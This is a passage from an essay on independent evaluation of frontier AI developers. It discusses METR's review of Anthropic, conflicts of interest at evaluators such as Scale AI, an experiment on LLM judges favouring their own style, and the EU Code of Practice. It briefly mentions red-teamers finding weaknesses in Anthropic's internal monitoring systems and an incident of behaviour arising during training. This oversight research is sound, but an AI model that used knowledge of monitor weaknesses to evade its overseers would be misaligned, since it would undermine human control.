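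The redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because METR's reviewers had far more information than an ordinary critic, their finding is more useful than a fully documented review of the public report alone.

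Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants could not audit people they had lived with or dated. He also rejects a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made with supervisors stationed inside banks, because a government can compel a bank to accept them.

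METR does not depend on one company's fees. It lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026 on its *Updates* page. METR has also criticized Anthropic despite personal ties to the company, though nobody can tell whether it would have been harsher without them. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports means little if Anthropic can decline to let METR write the next one.

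### Firms that supply training data and rank models

Some evaluators have developers as customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines data companies such as Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. Such a company could gain by choosing questions that favor a valuable client's models. In June 2025 Meta, whose models appeared on Scale AI's leaderboards, bought a 49% stake in the company.

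The rankings can be biased even if nobody tries to help a client. If the same specialists write training answers and mark the tests, they may prefer models that have learned their style. To simulate this, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two trained models' replies to 805 new requests.

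GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge shifted the result by 11.6 percentage points and changed which model ranked first. The experiment had no neutral judge, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from each judge. Human specialists may also favor their own style less than language models do.

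The argument for leaderboards like Scale AI's is that one company can keep the questions out of training data, control the conditions and employ expert markers. This addresses contamination well but doesn't resolve the conflict of interest. *Benchmarking is Broken* objects that a private test gives its owner sole control of access, updates and scoring. Scale AI has a commercial reason to be fair, since a ranking that nobody trusts is worth little. But customers can punish bias only if they can detect it, which is difficult when the test is secret.

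*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the staff who serve clients from those who rank models, as financial firms do. The statement would alert readers to a conflict of interest, but it would not correct a biased score. A data company could go further and use markers who have never written training answers. It could also pay a competitor to re-mark a random fifth of the replies, much as the engineering colleges rechecked the pollution readings.

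### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns some of these terms into general rules. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers that sign agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and in testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect trade secrets.

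Under the code, a developer does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, developers must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

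These rules protect secret questions and publication better than a private agreement that a company can rewrite for each project. But the developer still appoints its own evaluator before release, as the plants did in Gujarat, and the code creates no common fund to pay for the work.

### Too few people to separate every job

The code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator reflects a shortage of evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI. Small teams can still find a lot. METR's *Updates* page describes how one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from another organisation later did the same at OpenAI.

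If one organisation had to design such an exercise and another had to run it, both would need people who understood the company's systems. Suppose a tester spends one week learning the systems and two weeks looking for weaknesses. If two people split the work and both must learn the systems, the total rises from three weeks to four, with no extra time spent looking for weaknesses. Skilled testers also often find a weakness by changing the plan when they notice something odd, and the person running the attacks could not do that under this arrangement.

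Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a further reason to keep the jobs together. Tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm during training or while a company uses the model internally, so the evaluator has to follow the model's development from inside. Apollo would gain work from this policy, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, since the behaviour arose well before any final pre-release test. An evaluator who works inside a company for months will keep designing new tests in response to what it finds, and cannot easily hand each one to somebody else.

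The shortage is therefore a good reason not to require a separate designer and administrator for every evaluation, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose evaluators, pay them and edit their reports. In Gujarat, many of the same audit firms produced more honest reports under the new rules, without a second set of experts taking over half of their work. Paying evaluators from a common fund and setting a fixed limit on how long a company may delay their reports would take no time from the people who test models.

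Repeat checks take expert time, but less than a full split. If running the tests takes half of an evaluator's time, repeating a fifth of them adds about 10% to the work, plus the time the second team needs to learn the set-up. Custody and administration need fewer specialists, because a custodian can store test items and log who has seen them without being able to solve them, and an administrator can run a fixed test from a good protocol. The scarce experts can then design tests and search for failures that nobody has thought to test for.
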